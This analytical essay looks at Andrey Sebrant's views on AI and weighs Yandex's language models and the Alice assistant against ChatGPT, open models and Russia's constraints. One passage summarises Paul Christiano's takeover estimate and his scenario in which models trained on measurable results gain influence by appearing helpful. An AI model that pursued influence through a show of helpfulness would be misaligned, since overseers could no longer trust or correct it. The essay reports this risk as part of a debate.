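In the podcast interview Sebrant also described Western conferences at which respected intellectuals called for every effort to stop the development of "things like Facebook, Google, and programming in general". They feared that these technologies would change society for ever, and he agreed that they would. He thought the intellectuals wanted to keep the existing society whatever the consequences, even though it no longer suited the economy. They reminded him of the Marx–Engels–Lenin Institute in the USSR, where he had heard that communism was the pinnacle of human development, after which only small improvements would remain. He said that people who were pleased to have dealt with communism now spoke of liberal democracy in the same tone.

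This is a good point against anyone who thinks history has finished. But Sebrant then said that no thinker of the feudal age could have described developed capitalism, and that "we don't know what will happen next". If the future is that hard to foresee, nobody can be sure it will be an improvement, and some caution seems reasonable. When the interviewer, a historian, objected that supervisors had survived every earlier technological revolution, Sebrant replied that society had never rolled back. That claim is too strong, because Rome lost most of its inhabitants in the centuries after the western empire fell.

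The best-known attempt to slow AI was also much narrower than the ones he mocked. The day after the ITMO meetup, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on creating powerful AI, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories asked whether machines should fill information channels with propaganda and whether people should "automate away all the jobs", as quoted in Mezha's *Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and over 1,000 others are calling for a halt* (2023). A signatory could want both a pause and a very different society afterwards. Sebrant is not known to have responded publicly to the letter.

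After the meetup, Sebrant lectured in Belgrade on 25 October 2024. The announcement by the University of Belgrade (2024) calls him Yandex's director of strategic marketing, a newer title than the one he had at ITMO. The abstract, which does not name ChatGPT, calls the competition between powerful LLMs "captivating" but says that less visible developments are shaping the future of IT. It mentions AI in search, image editing and operating systems, then turns to robots. It suggests that general-purpose robotics is becoming as exciting a goal as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

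The abstract also does not mention catastrophic risk or regulation, and no later statement by Sebrant on either subject has been found. A few sentences advertising an hour's lecture are weak evidence of what he thinks, and he may well have discussed both on his podcast. His earlier remarks were dismissive. Questions about robots enslaving humanity annoyed him, and he said in the 2017 lecture that people who talk about enslavement overlook the AI they already use, such as the systems that check card payments. He described machines as "not enemies, not rivals, not competitors" but companions in intellectual work. The card payment example does show that people can live with machine learning, but fraud detectors cannot make plans, so it reveals little about systems that can.

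Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, takes a very different view. In *My views on "doom"* (April 2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. His earlier *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes one route to it, which starts with training that rewards models for good results on whatever people can measure. A model that seeks influence may do well in such training, because appearing helpful is a good way to gain influence. The 22 percent is a personal judgement, and other researchers would give a higher or a much lower figure. But Sebrant's case against people who want to preserve the present order does not address Christiano's argument, which is about what training teaches a model to pursue.

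## YandexGPT against ChatGPT, and Russia's place in AI

Sebrant has made no known public statement on how good YandexGPT is, how it compares with ChatGPT, or where Russia stands in AI. ITMO.NEWS reports no such comparison from the March 2023 meetup. According to Webcertain's short summary of its interview with him, he explained why Yandex tries to adopt new technologies early in Russia, but the summary leaves out his reasons. His one direct claim about competitiveness, the 7 percent of Turkish desktop searches he cited to RIAC, was about search and is more than ten years old.

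The comparison therefore has to rely on other people's evidence, and the result depends on what "competitive" means. A model can answer well in Russian without being among the best in the world, and a product can succeed in Russia even if its model meets neither standard.

### Answers in Russian

Yandex made its most direct comparison with ChatGPT in 2024. In an interview with the AI newsletter Turing Post, the company reported that YandexGPT 3 Pro did better than ChatGPT 3.5 in 64 percent of cases on average, and better than YandexGPT 2 in 67 percent.

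These figures come from side-by-side tests, in which both models get the same request and judges choose the better answer, ideally without knowing which model wrote it. Yandex used simple user requests as well as harder tasks, such as generating ideas and summarising or classifying information. The percentage shows how often the judges preferred a model's answer. It doesn't show how much better the answer was, or whether it was true. A judge who doesn't check the facts may prefer a warm, well-organised answer with the wrong tax deadline to a curt answer with the right one. With 100 requests, chance alone could move a 64 percent result by about nine points either way, and with 1,000 by about three.

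The choice of opponent matters even more, because a model can comfortably beat an old rival and still clearly lose to a new one. When YandexGPT 3 Pro came out in March 2024, GPT-4 had been available for a year. A common way to link such results, similar to chess ratings, is to convert them to odds. YandexGPT 3 Pro's 64 percent win rate against ChatGPT 3.5 means odds of about 1.8 to 1. If a stronger model beat ChatGPT 3.5 in 80 percent of comparisons, its odds would be 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 1.8 gives odds of about 2.2 to 1 for that model against YandexGPT 3 Pro, so it should win roughly 69 percent of the time.

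Like Yandex, Sber chose ChatGPT 3.5 for comparison. In a March 2024 presentation published by AdIndex, the bank compared it with GigaChat-29B on ten kinds of task, including logical reasoning, translation and text editing. The choice was reasonable because ChatGPT 3.5 was then the free version and the one most people knew, but neither test could show that a Russian model had caught up with OpenAI.

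Comparisons with a company's own earlier models are even less informative about rivals. According to Yandex Cloud's *YandexGPT API*, YandexGPT 5 Pro beats its predecessor in 67 percent of cases. After two such steps, the newest model would beat the oldest in about 80 percent of cases. That is real progress, but if OpenAI improved as quickly, the gap stayed the same. Progress in the length of text a model can handle is easier to measure. According to Yandex, YandexGPT 2 could analyse texts of up to a thousand characters in September 2023, and YandexGPT 4 could handle around 60 pages in October 2024.

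Yandex did better against outside competition in translation. www1.ru's *YandexGPT Tops Global Translation Quality Rankings* (2025) reports that Yandex Translate, with YandexGPT built in, came first of 22 systems in the DiBiMT study, ahead of ChatGPT, Google Translate and DeepL. The test is narrower than the headline suggests. DiBiMT checks whether a system picks the right meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "spring" in a sentence about a mattress, and Yandex came first for English into Russian. But this is a hard part of translation, and the result is good evidence that a Russian company can lead the world in a narrow task it cares about.

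Russian models do not always lead in Russian, however. Dubow (2025) argued in The Moscow Times that they lagged behind American models even in Russian, using Sber's GigaChat MAX as the main example. Dubow's comparison of model sizes is weak evidence for this. It put GigaChat MAX at 20 billion parameters and called this roughly equivalent to ChatGPT 3.5, but OpenAI has never confirmed that model's size, and parameter count is a poor guide to quality.

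Yandex's September 2026 model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used for each token, or piece of text. (CNews calls all 80 billion active in its opening sentence, but the rest of the article makes clear that this is the total.) In such a model, a small component called a router scores the available expert subnetworks for each token and sends the token to a few of them. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so this one needs about 6 billion, where a conventional network of the same size would need 160 billion. The design saves computation but not memory, because all 80 billion parameters must be ready for use, and at two bytes each they take up 160 gigabytes.

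CNews reports these results, which come from Yandex:

| Test | Rival | Result for Yandex's model |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Shared first place |
| Writing code | Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B-Base, with four times as many active parameters | Better |
| Knowledge of facts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a larger model | Better |

The new model also roughly matched Yandex's previous closed model, Alice AI LLM, which has three times as many parameters and seven times as many active ones. That may be the most useful result for Yandex, which is short of hardware.

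ChatGPT is not in the table. All three rivals are open models, which anyone can download, and Yandex tested the base versions, which lack the further training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI does not release the base models behind ChatGPT, so Yandex could not have compared like with like. The Qwen model that tied in mathematics has less than half as many total parameters as Yandex's model, and DeepSeek's "Flash" is the lighter model in its series. Yandex also wrote two of the tests itself. WikiWebFacts covers dates, events, definitions and people, while HardMultiQA uses anonymised data. Choosing the questions gives Yandex an advantage, but it published both tests, so others can check the results. The two tests are also meant to cover what Russian speakers need to know, which international tests tend to neglect. The results show that Yandex is competitive with open models of moderate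 size, at least in Russian, but not how far it is from the current ChatGPT.

### A product for the home market

Yandex is in a much stronger position selling products to Russians, because it can combine a decent model with services they already use. An early example was Neuro, a 2024 product that uses YandexGPT 3 to condense search results into one answer. Someone who asks which documents a child needs for a trip abroad gets one paragraph instead of ten links.

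With this arrangement, the model does not need to have memorised the rules and can use a page that changed yesterday. The search engine has to find the right page, and the model has to read it accurately. Either step can fail, since the top-ranked page may be out of date or the model may miss an exception in the source. Search quality matters as much as model quality, and Yandex has spent over two decades learning to search the Russian internet.

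About 70 percent of Russian search queries now go to Yandex and the other 30 percent to Google, according to Dmitry Masyuk, who heads Yandex's search and AI group (www1.ru, 2026). He gave Alice AI part of the credit. Yandex also says Russia is the only country where a local search engine beats Google when users choose freely. That is doubtful, because Naver leads Google in South Korea by some measures and the Russian choice is not entirely free. Since 2021, phones sold in Russia have had to come with Russian apps installed, and in 2022 the authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which then went bankrupt. bne IntelliNews' *Yandex captures 70% of Russia’s search market, outpacing Google* nevertheless claims that the Kremlin has placed no restrictions on Google's operations there. Yandex had built a strong search engine long before these measures, so they probably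 enlarged its lead without creating it.

Alice reaches a large part of the population. ITMO News reported in December 2025 that it had about 47 million users and that Valery Stromov, who runs Alice and smart devices at Yandex, led a team of over 700 working on it. Yandex gave a higher figure of 66 million monthly users in April 2024, but the two figures may not count the same devices and services, so they are weak evidence of a decline.

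Yandex claimed to be the first company in the world to add a next-generation language model to its virtual assistant when it put YandexGPT into Alice in May 2023. Amazon began releasing its equivalent version of Alexa in 2025. According to RB.RU's *Яндекс представил платформу для создания ИИ-агентов* (2026), people have been able to order a taxi or a delivery in the Alice AI chat since June 2026, and Yandex planned to let other companies build agents for it by the end of the year. OpenAI has no taxi service in Russia, so a more capable model alone would not let it offer the same thing.

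It is harder to say how many Russians prefer foreign models. In December 2023 the consultancy Yakov & Partners (2023) found that 20 percent of the Russian companies it surveyed used generative AI. All of those used OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI does not officially offer its services in Russia and customers have to find a way around the block. More than 90 percent also used Russian models, particularly YandexGPT for text and Sber's Kandinsky for images. The survey is three years old and covers companies, not the public, and the balance may have changed a good deal, especially since DeepSeek and other Chinese services became popular.

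### The gap with the world's leaders

Few observers think that Russian models equal the best American or Chinese ones. In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, written for the independent Russian business outlet The Bell, Mironenko credits Russian engineers with self-driving technology, a search engine that rivals Google, and voice assistants that converse better than Alexa or Siri. But Russia had no generative model to match the latest ChatGPT or cause a surprise like DeepSeek's. Mironenko writes that Russian companies began to explore language models seriously only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. Until then they had trained models for particular tasks and had not realized that the future lay in text generation and transformers.

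The account is plausible but a little too simple. Yandex was using transformers for search in 2020, and published its 100-billion-parameter model in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It had the technique and a large model, but lacked the further training and the product that would have made the model useful to ordinary people. Google was in a similar position and recovered. Starting late therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it matters what slowed Russian companies down afterwards.

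Dubow (2023), in *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race*, blamed international isolation and structural problems. One of these problems is that only a small share of the text available for training is in Russian, so developers have less data for a Russian model than for an English one. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, about 6 percent of pages are in Russian and more than 40 percent are in English.

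The best reply is that models learn across languages. A model that has learned from English text that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach needs only enough Russian to connect the Russian words with that fact. OpenAI tested this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) by translating a large multiple-choice exam into 26 languages. GPT-4 scored 82.7 percent in Russian and 85.5 percent in English, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.1 percent in English. Chinese makes up only about 5 percent of Common Crawl, yet Chinese companies have built excellent models. So a shortage of Russian text cannot explain much of Russia's lag.

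But the same reply is awkward for Yandex, because if an American model can learn most of what it needs from English, Russian companies lose much of their advantage in Russian. They still have an advantage on facts that appear mainly in Russian, such as local regulations or lines from Soviet cartoons. Their models were also once cheaper to run on Russian text, because tokenisers designed for English split Russian words into many small pieces, which made the text slower and more expensive to process. OpenAI narrowed that gap in May 2024 with GPT-4o, which needed 1.7 times fewer tokens for OpenAI's Russian example.

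Chips are a more serious constraint. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned exports of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia left the country. Russian factories cannot make anything comparable. Some hardware still gets through. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than a thousand servers with high-end Nvidia chips to Russia. But smuggled hardware is expensive and hard to plan a large data centre around.

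DeepSeek complicates this explanation. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Yandex's three supercomputers of 2021 together had nearly 3,800 of the older A100 chips, and on paper DeepSeek's cluster was less than twice as fast as these machines combined in 16-bit arithmetic. Yandex could not devote all of its machines to one model, and DeepSeek had other chips for its earlier experiments, but by this comparison Yandex still had enough hardware to attempt something similar. The gap is far wider for today's largest models, which American companies train on clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

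Money limits experiments as well as hardware. Stromov told Business FM (2026), a Moscow radio station, that investment in Alice AI was 20 to 30 times smaller than at Western competitors, which forced his team to find creative solutions. He has an interest in this comparison because it makes any result look more impressive. Quality does not rise in proportion to spending, and a company that follows the leaders can copy methods they paid to discover. But a company with a twentieth of the leaders' budget can afford fewer failed experiments, so a larger share of its experiments has to succeed.

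Russia has also lost IT specialists. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 of them, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not returned, though 80 percent of those who left still worked for Russian companies. Yandex split up in 2024, when its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to local investors. The parent kept a group of engineers who had moved abroad, renamed itself Nebius, and now rents out the kind of Nvidia hardware that Yandex can no longer buy openly.

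Others see these shortages as symptoms. Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) links Russia's absence to the concentration of political power in a small circle. According to the summary in bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026), the cause is fifteen years of stalled institutions rather than a lack of talent, since Russian entrepreneurs have built competitive online marketplaces and financial services in the same period. Experts cited in CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025) also point to a weak private sector and the war. China complicates any general rule, because power is concentrated there too. The argument works better as a claim about Russia, where investors have more reason to doubt that they will keep what they build.

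One way around these constraints is to start from someone else's model. T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5, which saved it the most expensive stage of training. Yandex may have done something similar. The proportions CNews gives for the older Alice AI LLM imply about 240 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B-A22B is almost the same size, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active. This is suggestive at most, since two companies can arrive at the same dimensions independently, but it helps explain why Yandex stressed that it had developed the new model from scratch, without foreign components. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model, but its users inherit the choices of its developers, who may not release the next one.

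A Russian product can be worth having without leading the world. Someone who wants a polite letter to a landlord will not notice the difference between a good model and the best one, and may care more that the service is cheap, works without a VPN and accepts Russian bank cards. This is a strong defence of Alice as a business, but a weaker one for programmers and scientists, whose hardest problems are often just beyond a merely good model. Alexander Boukhanovsky of ITMO told ITMO.NEWS that Russia has fewer scientists than the United States or China and needs "asymmetric solutions", such as AI that can build and test hypotheses. But that is among the most demanding uses of AI, and Russia's rivals can use their own, stronger models for it too.
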